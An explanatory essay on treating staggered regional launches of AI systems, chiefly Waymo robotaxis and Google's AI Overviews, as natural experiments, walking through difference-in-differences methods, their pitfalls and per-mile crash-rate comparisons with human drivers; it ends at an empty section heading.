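# Staggered regional AI rollouts as natural experiments on safety

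## What a staggered rollout is and what it could show

A staggered rollout is a launch that reaches different regions on different dates. AI companies often launch this way because a permit may cover only one state, an operator may have to learn the streets of each new city, and a small first market limits the damage if something goes wrong. For a few months or years, the product is available in some regions but not others, so researchers can compare them to estimate its effects.

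Robotaxis, or driverless taxis, have spread city by city. Waymo, the self-driving unit of Google's parent company Alphabet, opened its driverless service to the general public in Phoenix in October 2020 (Waymo, 2020). By September 2026, it was carrying passengers in 14 US cities, according to Waymo's *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026).

Google introduced AI Overviews, the AI-written answers above its search results, country by country. It added them to ordinary search in the United States in May 2024 and began doing so in EU countries only in early 2025 (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026, *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*). Between those dates, the same Google search could return an AI-written answer in Ohio but only links in Bavaria.

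Waymo's list has since grown by one. *Waymo débarque à Las Vegas avec ses taxis sans conducteur* (Loupia, 2026) reported that Las Vegas opened in mid-September as the company's fifteenth US city. The other fourteen are Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, San Diego, Austin, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio, Atlanta, Nashville, Miami, Orlando, Tampa and Denver. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) still counted 15 in mid-November, but *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026), published the same day, counted 13 operating areas. Anyone comparing regions therefore has to decide first what counts as one.

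### What happened, minus what would have happened

The effect of a system on a place is the difference between what happened there and what would have happened without the system, which researchers call the counterfactual. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, because Phoenix cannot both have robotaxis in 2026 and not have them. Every method for measuring an effect therefore has to estimate it, and the methods differ mainly in how good the estimate is. Three familiar kinds of safety evidence either include no such estimate or rely on a poor one.

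Before release, Waymo puts its cars through closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads, and it spent months checking their performance on local streets before it admitted riders in Denver, San Diego and Tampa. Tests like these measure how the cars drive, but they cannot measure how many people will give up driving or the bus once they can hail one, how other motorists will behave around them, or how much traffic the empty cars will add. They can also miss problems with the driving itself. Waymo stopped its freeway rides in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones, filed a software recall covering 3,871 vehicles, and brought the rides back in late July. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into a construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, south of San Francisco (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*).

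That event belongs on an incident list, the second familiar kind of evidence. When California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, it cited the event and a Waymo car's attempt the next day to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic. The department may well have been right to act on so little evidence, since a regulator who sees a hazard to road workers does not need to wait for a statistical analysis. But two incidents don't establish a rate without a count of the work zones the cars passed without trouble. They also don't show what would have happened with human drivers, who drive into closed lanes too. An incident list also omits the crashes that a robotaxi avoided.

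A before-and-after comparison assumes that nothing would have changed without the rollout. If a city records 1,000 crashes in the year before robotaxis arrive and 900 in the year after, the robotaxis may not have caused the drop. Crashes also rise and fall with the weather, fuel prices, policing and the age of the cars, any of which could have changed in the same year. Web traffic also changes for other reasons. In Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan's data, average search traffic to English Wikipedia articles fell by about 16 percent after AI Overviews launched in the United States, but traffic to the German versions of the same articles fell by about 11 percent with no such launch in Germany.

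The remedy is to look at a second city, one that did not get robotaxis.

| | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| City with robotaxis | 1,000 | 900 | −100 |
| City without robotaxis | 1,000 | 950 | −50 |
| Difference between the changes | | | −50 |

The city with robotaxis is the treated region, and the city without them is the comparison region. Crashes fell by 50 in the comparison region for reasons unrelated to robotaxis, so the best guess is that they would have fallen by 50 in the treated region anyway, to 950. They actually fell to 900, so the estimated effect of robotaxis is 50 fewer crashes, half of what the before-and-after comparison gave. This is the simplest form of difference-in-differences, the method behind most studies of staggered rollouts. The estimate is reliable only if crashes in the two cities would have changed by the same amount without robotaxis.

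The estimate is also subject to large chance errors. If crashes happen independently of one another, a yearly count near 1,000 will vary by about 32 (its square root) through chance alone. The estimate uses four such counts, and their chance errors combine to √(1,000 + 900 + 1,000 + 950), or about 62. This is larger than the estimated effect, so one pair of cities is weak evidence. Averaging over fifteen such pairs would reduce the error to about 16, making an effect of minus 50 easy to distinguish from chance.

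### Why some places went first

Adding more regions reduces chance error, but it doesn't correct for bias in how the company chooses where to launch. Suppose a company prefers to launch in cities where crashes are already falling by 30 a year more than elsewhere. Every pair of cities then has an error of minus 30 on top of the chance error. Whether the researcher averages fifteen pairs or five hundred, the estimate will still be off by 30, and with more pairs the researcher will be more confident in the wrong number.

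The first thing to establish about a staggered rollout is why regions received the AI system in the order they did. In a natural experiment, events outside researchers' control give some groups a treatment and not others, in a way that lets researchers estimate its effect. In a regional rollout, those events are whatever decided the order. The estimate is credible to the extent that they were unrelated to how the outcome would have changed in each region without the AI system.

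In most rollouts the company decides where and when to launch, for commercial and technical reasons that are seldom unrelated to safety. Before its Las Vegas launch, Waymo (2025) wrote that driving there was "similar to cities where we already operate". That is a sensible reason to launch there, but it makes comparison harder because the treated cities resemble one another and may differ from the rest. Of the 15 cities on the list, for example, only Denver regularly gets heavy snow. A hard winter in the north would increase crashes in Chicago, Boston and Minneapolis but in hardly any of the cities that have Waymo, and a careless comparison would attribute the difference to the robotaxis. Google's rollout order raises a similar worry. The company began in its home market, where people may have been moving from search engines to chatbots at a different pace than in Germany.

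Sometimes a government sets the date by granting or withdrawing permission. This can be much better for the researcher, because the timing may be unrelated to safety. If a crowded hearing calendar delays a permit from May to August, for example, the delay has nothing to do with local crash trends. But permission seldom fully determines when service starts. *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reported that California's utilities regulator cleared Waymo for both San Diego and Sacramento in August 2026. San Diego had its first public riders within weeks, while Sacramento was still not among Waymo's 15 cities in November. The regulator set the earliest possible date for both cities, but Waymo chose which to open first.

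Another drawback of bans is that they usually follow trouble. If incidents bunch together partly by chance, the months after a ban will tend to look better than the weeks before it, whether or not the ban did anything. The California freeway ban shows another way such an experiment can fail. According to Aguilar Prieto, Waymo had allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. When the ban took effect on 11 November, the two Californian areas lost their freeway rides and the other three could have served as the comparison, but Waymo then paused freeway rides in every market. A researcher can still compare the five areas that lost freeway rides with the eight that never had them, but that comparison again depends on where Waymo chose to allow freeway driving.

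Choosing the rollout order at random avoids these problems. If a lottery decides which cities get a system first, the early and late cities can differ only by chance, and chance is the only source of error that including more cities reduces. Nothing suggests that Waymo or Google chose their rollout order at random.

### On offer and in use

Even with a perfect order, a researcher still has to establish what the early places got early, and when. San Diego has at least four candidate start dates. In July 2026, Quartz (2026) reported that Waymo would begin running driverless cars there with only its own employees as passengers. The first members of the public rode in early September, by invitation from a waiting list. On 14 October, Waymo let anyone in the city download the app and hail a car (Waymo, 2026), and at the end of that month it extended the service north to La Jolla. A researcher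 who dates the launch to October will count September's public rides as part of the "before" period, which shrinks the estimate of any effect the rides had. In Las Vegas, the "before" period already included robotaxis, because Zoox, a rival company, had been selling driverless rides there since August.

The difference between a system being available and people using it matters throughout this subject. The availability effect is the effect of offering a system in a region, and the use effect is the effect of people using it. Suppose a tenth of a region's people adopt a system, and it changes an outcome by 20 percent for them and for nobody else. The use effect is 20 percent, but the availability effect, measured as the change in the regional average, is 2 percent. Mistaking one for the other gives an answer that is wrong by a factor of ten.

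Comparisons between regions normally yield the availability effect, because the regions differ in launch date. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan describe their estimates as "analogous to intent-to-treat effects" because only about 40 percent of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States and Google shows an AI Overview for only some queries. In medical trials, an intent-to-treat effect is the effect of assigning patients to a treatment, whether or not they take it.

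Dividing 2 percent by one tenth gives back the 20 percent, but this is the effect of use only if the system doesn't affect non-users, and robotaxis do. A pedestrian benefits when a more careful car avoids hitting them, and a cyclist stuck behind a stopped robotaxi is worse off. This problem matters little to a city council deciding whether to admit robotaxis, because the council needs to know the effect of admitting them, including on bystanders. It matters more to someone deciding whether to ride in one, who needs to know the risk of the ride.

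Published safety figures for robotaxis mostly measure risk per mile. Waymo reports that its cars were in 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have been across 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas up to the end of June 2026, a reduction of 82 percent. Those figures imply roughly 1,026 expected crashes and 185 actual ones. This is far more useful than a list of incidents because it includes both a distance and a comparison. But the comparison is with humans driving the same miles, and many of those miles might not have been driven without robotaxis.

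Using state data, Hubbard (2026) found in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half of the miles Waymo now drives in California carry no passenger. A five-mile ride therefore takes, very roughly, ten miles of driving. If each robotaxi mile has about a fifth of the crash risk of a human-driven mile, which is close to Waymo's figure, those ten miles carry as much risk as two miles of human driving. Replacing a five-mile trip in the passenger's own car with that ride would cut expected crashes by more than half, but replacing a train trip, which adds almost no crash risk to the streets, would add the risk of two miles of human driving.

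The crash rate per mile is the same in both cases, but the number of crashes in the city falls if enough riders would otherwise have driven, and rises if most would otherwise have taken the train or walked. Measuring this effect requires counting all the city's crashes, including those that involve no robotaxi, and robotaxis must do enough of the city's driving to change the total detectably.

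## How the effect is estimated when regions start at different times

The two-city table worked because one city got robotaxis and the other never did. In a real rollout, most regions eventually get the system. Phoenix has had Waymo's driverless service since 2020 and Denver only since 2026, so Denver can serve as a comparison region for Phoenix for more than five years before it becomes a treated region. A researcher therefore has to decide which cities to compare, over which years, and how to average the results. For many years economists used a standard regression that fixes these choices automatically, but it can give an answer with the wrong sign if the effect grows over time. The effects of AI systems are likely to grow because fleets expand and more people use the product.

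### The quantity to estimate

Yᵢₜ(g) is the number of crashes city i would have in period t if robotaxis launched there in period g, and Yᵢₜ(∞) is the number if they never launched. Statisticians call these potential outcomes. Robotaxis launched in Phoenix in 2020, so the city's recorded crash count for 2026 is Y(2020), and Y(∞) is the counterfactual.

The effect on one city in one period is Yᵢₜ(g) − Yᵢₜ(∞). Estimating it separately for every city asks too much of the data, so researchers group cities with the same launch date into a cohort and average:

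ATT(g, t) = E[Yₜ(g) − Yₜ(∞) | G = g]

Here G is the period in which a city actually launched, E means "average", and ATT stands for "average treatment effect on the treated". Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, call this the group-time average treatment effect. For instance, ATT(2024, 2026) is the effect in 2026 on the cities that launched in 2024. The effect on a city outside that group, such as Boston, might be different.

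The average also needs weights, which determine whose experience it describes. *Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, 2025) shows this with Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Twenty-two states opened it to more adults in 2014, while others did so later or not at all. If every county counts equally, deaths per 100,000 adults aged 20 to 64 rose by 0.1 more in the expansion counties than in the comparison counties between 2013 and 2014. If counties are weighted by population, deaths rose by 2.6 less in the expansion counties. Both figures are valid, but the first describes the average county and the second the average adult. A robotaxi study must also choose between estimating the effect for the average city, with San Antonio counting as much as Los Angeles, and for the average resident.

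### What has to be true

Estimating Y(∞) for a treated city takes four assumptions.

Parallel trends is the assumption that average crashes would have changed by the same amount in every cohort if no city had launched. In symbols, E[Yₜ(∞) − Yₜ₋₁(∞) | G = g] is the same for every g. Cohorts can have different crash levels, because the subtraction removes those differences. The assumption fails if the company prefers cities where crashes are already falling, as in the earlier example.

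The risk of bias depends on what the company or the city was reacting to. Baker and colleagues explain that selection on permanent features can be harmless. A preference for wide streets and dry weather need not bias the estimate, provided that crashes in such cities don't follow a different trend. Selection on recent fluctuations is much more likely to bias it. A city that admits robotaxis after an unusually bad year for crashes would probably have improved anyway, for the same reason that the months after a ban tend to look better.

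Whether trends are parallel also depends on the scale used to measure the outcome. Suppose crashes fall by 5 percent everywhere, from 1,000 to 950 in a big city with robotaxis and from 200 to 190 in a small city without them. The trends are parallel in percentage terms, so the estimated effect is zero. But crashes fell by 40 more in the big city, so a careless researcher who compared counts would report that robotaxis prevented 40 crashes.

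No anticipation means that a future launch has no effect before it happens, so Yᵢₜ(g) = Yᵢₜ(∞) for every period before g. This assumption fails if a transit agency cuts its night buses because robotaxis are coming in the spring, or if publishers lay off writers when a search company announces AI answers for their country, months before the answers appear. Researchers can often fix the problem by counting the announcement as the start of treatment, if they know when the news got out.

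No interference means that each region's outcome depends only on its own launch. Suppose robotaxis launch in Phoenix, and human ride-hailing drivers who lose fares there move to Tucson, where their driving causes more crashes. Tucson is then a poor comparison city, because the Phoenix launch raised its crash count and Phoenix looks safer by comparison. Interference can also shrink an estimate. If students in a country without a chatbot copy essays that students in another country wrote with it, the two countries' essays become more alike and the measured effect falls.

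Finally, "treated" has to mean the same thing in every region and throughout the study. A software update partway through breaks this assumption, as does replacing the model behind a chatbot without changing the product's name. The comparison with untreated regions may still be valid, but it estimates the effect of whichever versions were running. If a city's crashes fall further in its second year, the cause could be a bigger fleet or better software, and a forecast for the next city depends on which it was. Regions can also receive different doses, such as 50 robotaxis in one city and 1,000 in another. *Difference-in-Differences with a Continuous Treatment* (2021) addresses this problem. Waymo's withdrawal from freeways is harder to handle because the methods below assume that a treatment continues once it has started.

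### How the standard regression goes wrong

The traditional way to estimate the effect is the two-way fixed effects regression:

Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + λₜ + βDᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

Dᵢₜ is 1 if city i has robotaxis in period t and 0 otherwise. The term αᵢ absorbs each city's usual level of crashes, λₜ absorbs whatever affects all cities in the same period, and εᵢₜ is the remaining error. β is meant to measure the effect of robotaxis. With two cities and two periods, β equals the simple difference-in-differences. Researchers long assumed that β had the same meaning in larger rollouts, and they used the method widely. In *Two-way fixed effects estimators with heterogeneous treatment effects*, de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille (2018) found that about 20 percent of the empirical articles published in the *American Economic Review* between 2010 and 2012 used regressions of this type.

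Two cities and three periods are enough to show the problem. Without robotaxis, cities A and B would each have 100 crashes in every period. Robotaxis cut crashes by 10 in their first period in a city and by 30 in their second. They launch in city A in period 2 and in city B in period 3.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| City A | 100 | 90 | 70 |
| City B | 100 | 100 | 90 |

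Robotaxis helped in every period they operated. The three effects are −10 and −30 in A and −10 in B, an average of about −16.7. The regression gives β = 0, even though the data have no noise and parallel trends holds perfectly.

*Difference-in-differences with variation in treatment timing* (Goodman-Bacon, 2021) showed that the regression coefficient is a weighted average of all the two-group, two-period comparisons in the data. This example has two, with equal weight. Between periods 1 and 2, A launches robotaxis before B does. Crashes fall by 10 in A and don't change in B, so the comparison gives −10, the correct effect. Between periods 2 and 3, B launches and is compared with A, which already has robotaxis. Crashes fall by 10 in B but by 20 in A, because A's robotaxis are becoming more useful, so this comparison gives −10 − (−20) = +10. Averaging the two comparisons gives a coefficient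 of 0.

Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess (2021), in *Revisiting Event Study Designs*, call comparisons with regions that are already treated "forbidden comparisons". De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille work through the same layout of two groups and three periods and express the result as weights on the individual effects:

β = (A's effect in period 2) + ½ (B's effect in period 3) − ½ (A's effect in period 3)

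With the numbers above, β is −10 − 5 + 15 = 0. Because A's period 3 effect is subtracted, a larger benefit in that period makes robotaxis look worse. If robotaxis had cut A's crashes by 50 in period 3 instead of 30, β would be +10, and the researcher would conclude that robotaxis cause crashes.

The negative weight arises because the regression compares D in each cell with the value it predicts from the city and period averages. City A has robotaxis in two thirds of the periods, all cities have them in period 3, and the overall average of D is one half. The regression therefore predicts a D of 2/3 + 1 − 1/2, or 7/6, for A in period 3. The actual value is only 1, so the regression uses this cell as if it were untreated.

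According to Goodman-Bacon, a causal reading of β requires effects that are constant over time as well as parallel trends. Differences between cities are less of a problem. If robotaxis always prevented 10 crashes per period in A and 30 in B, β would still be a proper average of the two, though perhaps an oddly weighted one. *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2021) makes this point in general form. The trouble comes from effects that grow over time, as a robotaxi fleet's effect should when the fleet expands from a few dozen cars to a thousand. The same error occurs with harms. If robotaxis in the example instead caused 10 extra crashes at first and 30 later, the regression would again give 0.

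Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, used AI agents to replicate 1,430 regressions from 116 economics papers and re-estimate them with two of the newer methods. The sign of the estimate changed in 12.0 percent of comparisons with one method and 14.9 percent with the other, but much of that was noise around small effects. Hull puts the probability that the old regression gives a statistically significant result with the wrong sign at between 0.7 and 2.4 percent, which is fairly reassuring. However, Hull excluded analyses with fewer than ten effective clusters (roughly, independent regions) because their estimates are unstable, and a rollout with a handful of launches could easily have fewer than that.

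The size of the error also depends on how many regions never launch. If the example included a city C that had 100 crashes in every period and never got robotaxis, β would move from 0 to −10. With ten such cities, it would be −14.3. As the number of such cities grows, β approaches −15, which falls short of the true average of −16.7 but still clearly shows an effect. US robotaxis resemble the case with many such cities, since most US cities still have none. A search or chatbot feature that eventually reaches nearly every country is much closer to the two-city example, so the choice of method could determine whether a study finds an effect.

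### Comparing only with regions that are still waiting

The newer methods all leave out the forbidden comparisons. Callaway and Sant'Anna's is the easiest to follow, because it consists of many small tables like the one in the previous section:

1. Sort the regions into cohorts by launch date.
2. For cohort g and a later period t, calculate the change in the average outcome since period g − 1, the last one before the launch.
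3. Calculate the change over the same periods in regions that have not launched by period t.
4. Subtract the second change from the first. The result is the estimate of ATT(g, t).
5. Average the estimates with weights chosen for the question at hand.

With only cities A and B, this procedure gives −10 for A in period 2. It rightly gives no estimate for period 3, because both cities have robotaxis by then and the table doesn't show what would have happened without them. With city C as well, the procedure recovers −10, −30 and −10. The researcher can average all three to get −16.7, or average by time since launch and report −10 for the first period and −30 for the second. A regulator deciding whether to let a fleet expand would want the breakdown by time since launch.

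The comparison group can be regions that never get the product or all regions that don't have it yet. Never-treated regions are available for the whole study, but the company may have avoided them for reasons that also affect the outcome, as with snowy cities and robotaxis. Regions that get the product later are probably more like the early ones, but their number shrinks with each launch, and people there may already be preparing for the product. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), a study of software projects that adopted the AI coding tool Cursor at different dates, used the not-yet-treated group for its version of Callaway and Sant'Anna's method. Goodman-Bacon's plain-language guide, *So You've Been Told to Do My Difference-in-Differences Thing* (2019), points out that using later-treated regions shortens the follow-up because they eventually get treated too, and no statistical method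 can fix this. If a feature reaches every country within nine months, this comparison can't estimate its effects after two years.

Researchers usually present results in an event study, a graph with one estimate for each period before and after the launch. The older method replaced D in the regression with a separate indicator for each distance from the launch, such as two years before or one year after. Abraham and Sun (2018), in *Estimating Dynamic Treatment Effects in Event Studies with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, showed that if cohorts respond differently, each of these estimates can pick up effects from other periods. The estimate for two years before launch can include effects from after the launch, so the graph may show a worrying trend before launch where none exists or hide a real one. In data on older Americans, the conventional regression suggested that going to hospital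 lowered people's out-of-pocket medical spending and raised their earnings. Abraham and Sun's own estimator gave the opposite signs, which are far more plausible.

The method economists usually cite as "Sun and Abraham" estimates a separate effect for each cohort at each time before and after launch, then averages across cohorts according to their size. Suppose the 2021 robotaxi cities launched with clumsy software and the 2025 cities with good software. The estimate for one year after launch is then an average of a weak effect and a strong one, and neither effect enters the pre-launch estimates.

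Borusyak and colleagues instead set aside every observation from a region that already has the product and use the rest to estimate the region terms αᵢ and the period terms λₜ. In the example with city C, the remaining observations are A in period 1, B in periods 1 and 2, and C in all periods, and they all equal 100. From these they fill in, or impute, what A would have had in periods 2 and 3 and B in period 3 without the product, which is 100 each time. They then subtract the imputed values from the actual 90, 70 and 90 to get the three effects, and average them.

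In such tidy data, imputation and group-time effects give identical estimates. In real data, imputation is often more precise because it uses all the pre-launch periods as a baseline instead of only the last one. When Borusyak and colleagues estimated how much American households spent out of their tax rebates, the confidence intervals from Sun and Abraham's method were 2 to 3.5 times as long as those from imputation. In Hull's replications, standard errors were on average 9 percent larger with imputation than with the old regression, and 40 percent larger with averaged group-time effects.

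The extra precision requires a stronger assumption, that parallel trends hold in the years before the launch as well as after it. In 2020 the pandemic reduced traffic much more in some American cities than in others. If traffic collapsed in San Francisco but not in Houston, a baseline that includes 2020 builds that difference into the estimate, whereas a baseline of 2023 alone avoids it. I expect most robotaxi studies to face this problem.

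None of these methods corrects for the way the company chose its cities.

### Building a comparison region

When only one or a few regions are treated, an average of all the others may be a bad match. A synthetic control is a weighted average of comparison regions, with weights that are zero or positive and add up to one. The researcher chooses the weights to minimize the squared gaps between this average and the treated region over the pre-launch periods. The method suits cases like the arrival of ride-hailing in Vancouver, where one city changed and many others could serve as comparisons.

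Here is an invented case in which robotaxis launch at the start of year 4.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City with robotaxis | 100 | 104 | 98 | 92 |
| City P | 80 | 90 | 70 | 84 |
| City Q | 120 | 118 | 126 | 116 |
| Half P, half Q | 100 | 104 | 98 | 100 |

Neither P nor Q alone matches the treated city's crash trend. An ordinary difference-in-differences from year 3 to year 4 gives an effect of −20 crashes with P as the comparison and +4 with Q. But the average of P and Q matches the treated city's crash count in all three earlier years, through a rise and a fall. In year 4 the average is 100 crashes and the treated city has 92, so the estimated effect is −8.

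The reason to trust the −8 is that a mixture which followed the city through several ups and downs probably responds to the same weather, fuel prices and driving habits. This reason is much weaker when the pre-launch record is short. With forty candidate cities and three years of data, some mixture will fit almost perfectly by luck and then diverge from the city, so a long record is worth more than a long list of candidates. The method also can't match an extreme region, because an average never exceeds its largest member. No mixture of smaller cities has as many crashes as Los Angeles, for example, though using crashes per resident may solve that. A comparison city with its own robotaxis distorts the mixture just as it distorts the regression. In a staggered rollout, the researcher can build a synthetic control for each launched city from cities that haven't launched yet, and then average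 the estimates.

### What the years before launch can show

Published studies nearly always defend the assumption of parallel trends with a graph of the pre-launch years. They treat similar crash trends in the early and late cities before the launch as evidence that the trends would have stayed similar without it.

Matching trends before the launch support the assumption but can't prove it, because it concerns what would have happened after the launch date without the launch. Suppose crashes in two cities move in step for five years. Then one city elects a mayor who invites Waymo in and, in the same month, lowers the speed limit on every residential street. The estimate would be wrong despite the matching trends, because it would attribute the effect of the lower speed limits to Waymo. Conversely, a divergence eight years before the launch doesn't necessarily undermine the assumption, since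 its causes may no longer matter.

When the data are noisy, a test for diverging trends before the rollout has little power, so it is easy to pass. In the Medicaid example, the pre-2014 differences between expansion and comparison counties average about 2.3 deaths per 100,000, more than nearly all of the estimated effects after 2014. None of these differences is statistically distinguishable from zero, so many authors would report them as support for parallel trends. Keeping only the studies that pass the test can even worsen the bias in the published results.

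A better approach is to ask how unequal the trends would have to be to overturn the result, using a method the economists Ashesh Rambachan and Jonathan Roth published in 2023. Researchers find the largest change in the gap between the two groups from one period to the next before the treatment. They then assume that after the treatment the trends diverge by no more than M times that change per period. Parallel trends is the special case M = 0, while M = 1 lets the trends diverge in each period by up to the largest change seen before the treatment.

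Baker and colleagues apply this to the Medicaid estimate for 2014, a fall of 2.6 deaths per 100,000. The worst gap in the earlier years was about 4, so with M = 1 the true effect could be anywhere from −6.6 to +1.4 (−2.6 ± 4). Including the sampling error in both the estimate and the earlier gaps widens the interval to between −11.1 and +5.1. The data are therefore compatible with either a large benefit or a substantial harm. The interval for 2015 is even wider, because the divergence over two years can reach 8.

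The same calculation also gives the smallest permitted divergence at which the range for 2014 includes zero. Leaving sampling error aside, this is 2.6, or M = 0.65. Anyone who concludes from this evidence that Medicaid saved lives in 2014 therefore has to believe that the trends diverged by less than 65% of their worst earlier gap. People can argue about that claim, and I find it much more useful than a verdict that the trends "look parallel". If a robotaxi study reported its own value of M, a sceptical city council could decide how much divergence it finds credible.

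### Few regions and placebo launches

A standard error measures how far an estimate typically differs from the true value by chance. For the two-city table it was about 62 crashes, but that figure accounts only for random variation in crashes that happen independently of one another. Events such as a bridge closing or the police no longer enforcing speed limits can also change a whole city's total for the year. If such events typically shift each city's total for each year by about 30 crashes, the standard error rises from 62 to about 86.

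Splitting a region's yearly data into months doesn't produce twelve independent observations. If a city's main bridge is closed all year, the closure affects all twelve monthly counts, and a formula that treats them as independent will give a standard error that is much too small. Most researchers therefore "cluster" their standard errors by region, which allows the errors within a region to be related in any way and assumes independence only between regions.

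Clustered standard errors work well with many treated and many comparison regions, but they fail when only one region is treated. The coefficient β then applies only to that region, and the regression sets it so that the region's residuals average zero after the launch. Because the clustered formula calculates uncertainty from those residuals, it includes none from the treated region, even though that region's random shocks directly affect the estimate. With one treated region, 20 comparison regions and shocks of equal size everywhere, the standard error is between four and five times too small. A second and third launch reduce this understatement, but slowly.

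Researchers also disagree about what counts as one region. States decided whether to expand Medicaid, but Baker and colleagues cluster by county, which gives them more than two thousand units instead of a few dozen. They acknowledge that this choice is controversial and defend it by treating statewide shocks as possible violations of parallel trends, which leaves those shocks out of the standard error. The same problem would arise for AI if a company launched in a dozen countries on one day after a single legal decision. The confidence interval would depend heavily on whether researchers counted that as one launch or twelve.

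Placebo tests don't use the formula. The researcher repeats the entire analysis for each comparison region in turn, pretending that the launch happened there and leaving out the region with the real launch. Since none of the comparison regions had robotaxis, the spread of the false effects shows how large an estimated effect chance can produce.

Suppose the synthetic control study above had 19 comparison cities, and two of them produced false effects larger in size than the real estimate of −8. The real estimate would then rank third of 20. If robotaxis had no effect and every city was equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, the chance of ranking in the top three would be 3 in 20. This probability, the p-value, is 15 percent, so the evidence of an effect is weak. Ranking first would lower the p-value only to 5 percent, and with ten cities in total it could never fall below 10 percent,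 however many crashes the robotaxis prevented. Some cities produce large false effects because their synthetic controls fitted poorly even before the launch, so researchers often divide each estimate by the size of that misfit before ranking them.

Having more launches makes a much smaller p-value possible. If three of 20 cities launched, there are 1,140 ways to pick three cities. The researcher can compare the real estimate with the estimate for every other trio, keeping the same set of launch dates, so the smallest possible p-value is below 0.1 percent.

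The ranking is fair only if every city was equally likely to be chosen. Baker and colleagues note that this style of inference traditionally rests on random assignment, a much stronger requirement than parallel trends. A company that follows an expansion plan rather than a lottery does not meet it. If the launch cities are dry and winter weather makes crash totals fluctuate in the placebo cities, the false effects will spread too widely, and the test may miss a real improvement. If the placebo cities are unusually steady, the test may mistake a chance drop in crashes for an improvement. The researcher can restrict the placebos to cities that the company seriously considered, but if only nine remain beside a single launch city, the p-value again cannot fall below 10 percent.

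## Robotaxi crashes per mile compared with human drivers, city by city

The best-known figures on robotaxi safety come from a much simpler calculation than these. A researcher divides robotaxi crashes in a city by the miles the robotaxis drove, then does the same for human drivers in the same area and years. If robotaxis have one crash per million miles and humans have four, the rate ratio is 0.25, which means the robotaxi rate is 75 percent lower.

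This calculation compares robotaxi crashes with those expected of an average local driver over the same number of miles. Unlike difference-in-differences, it uses no data from before the launch or from cities without robotaxis. If robotaxis drive on quieter streets or at more dangerous hours than everyone else, that difference biases the estimate. The advantage is precision, because the researcher doesn't have to find the effect of a few hundred cars among all of a city's crashes.

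In 2022 the United States had about 5.9 million police-reported crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles. Waymo calculates this as 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. Robotaxi companies count their own crashed vehicles, so their rates should be compared with 3.3. Using 1.9 would inflate the robotaxis' relative crash rate by about 70 percent.

To prevent mistakes in such comparisons, researchers from Waymo, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and other institutions published the RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) checklist in 2025. They recommend matching the two sides' reporting rules, roads and places as closely as the data allow, and giving crashes per mile instead of miles per crash. Suppose one robotaxi fleet drives 1 million miles per crash where human drivers average 750,000, and another drives 500,000 where human drivers average 250,000. Both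 fleets drive 250,000 more miles per crash than humans, but the first has 25 percent fewer crashes per mile and the second has 50 percent fewer.

### The IIHS study

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is a preprint from the IIHS, a research body funded by American car insurers. It covers July 2021 to December 2024 and uses the crash reports that robotaxi companies must file with the federal government. The researchers merged duplicates, which reduced 1,692 records to 977 incidents. They then dropped about a quarter of these because the incident happened off public roads, a human was driving, or there was no real crash, such as when a car scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot.

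That left 736 incidents, most of them trivial. Companies had to report almost any contact, while human drivers fail to report more than half of their crashes to the police. To make the data comparable, the three authors read the companies' written account of each incident and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors or well-known company name. An airbag deployment always counted as reportable, but a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene usually did not. Two of the three had to agree, and they discussed the remaining cases until they settled them.

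The count of 159 crashes includes 80 incidents where the answer was "yes" and 79 where it was "maybe". Of these crashes, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver. Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so no crash rate could be calculated for the other companies.

| | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
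|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All four | 64 | 50.0 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

Waymo's overall crash rate is 0.32 times the human rate, with a 95 percent interval from 0.25 to 0.40. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from Waymo's 64 crashes, since the human rate is based on about 900,000. Austin has too few crashes for a useful comparison. Waymo had two there, and human drivers would have had 1.9 over the same distance, which is compatible with anything from about an eighth of the human rate to almost four times it.

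Waymo's cars had 85 percent fewer single-vehicle crashes per mile than human drivers and ran into the back of another car 91 percent less often, though the second figure rests on only two crashes. Teoh and colleagues also found that Waymo's cars were hit from behind 40 percent less often, with an interval that just includes no difference. Abrupt braking by robotaxis would be expected to make these crashes more common. Waymo had only three crashes with cyclists, too few to show whether its rate was higher or lower than that of human drivers (the interval for the rate ratio runs from 0.38 to 3.69).

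### How much depends on the coding

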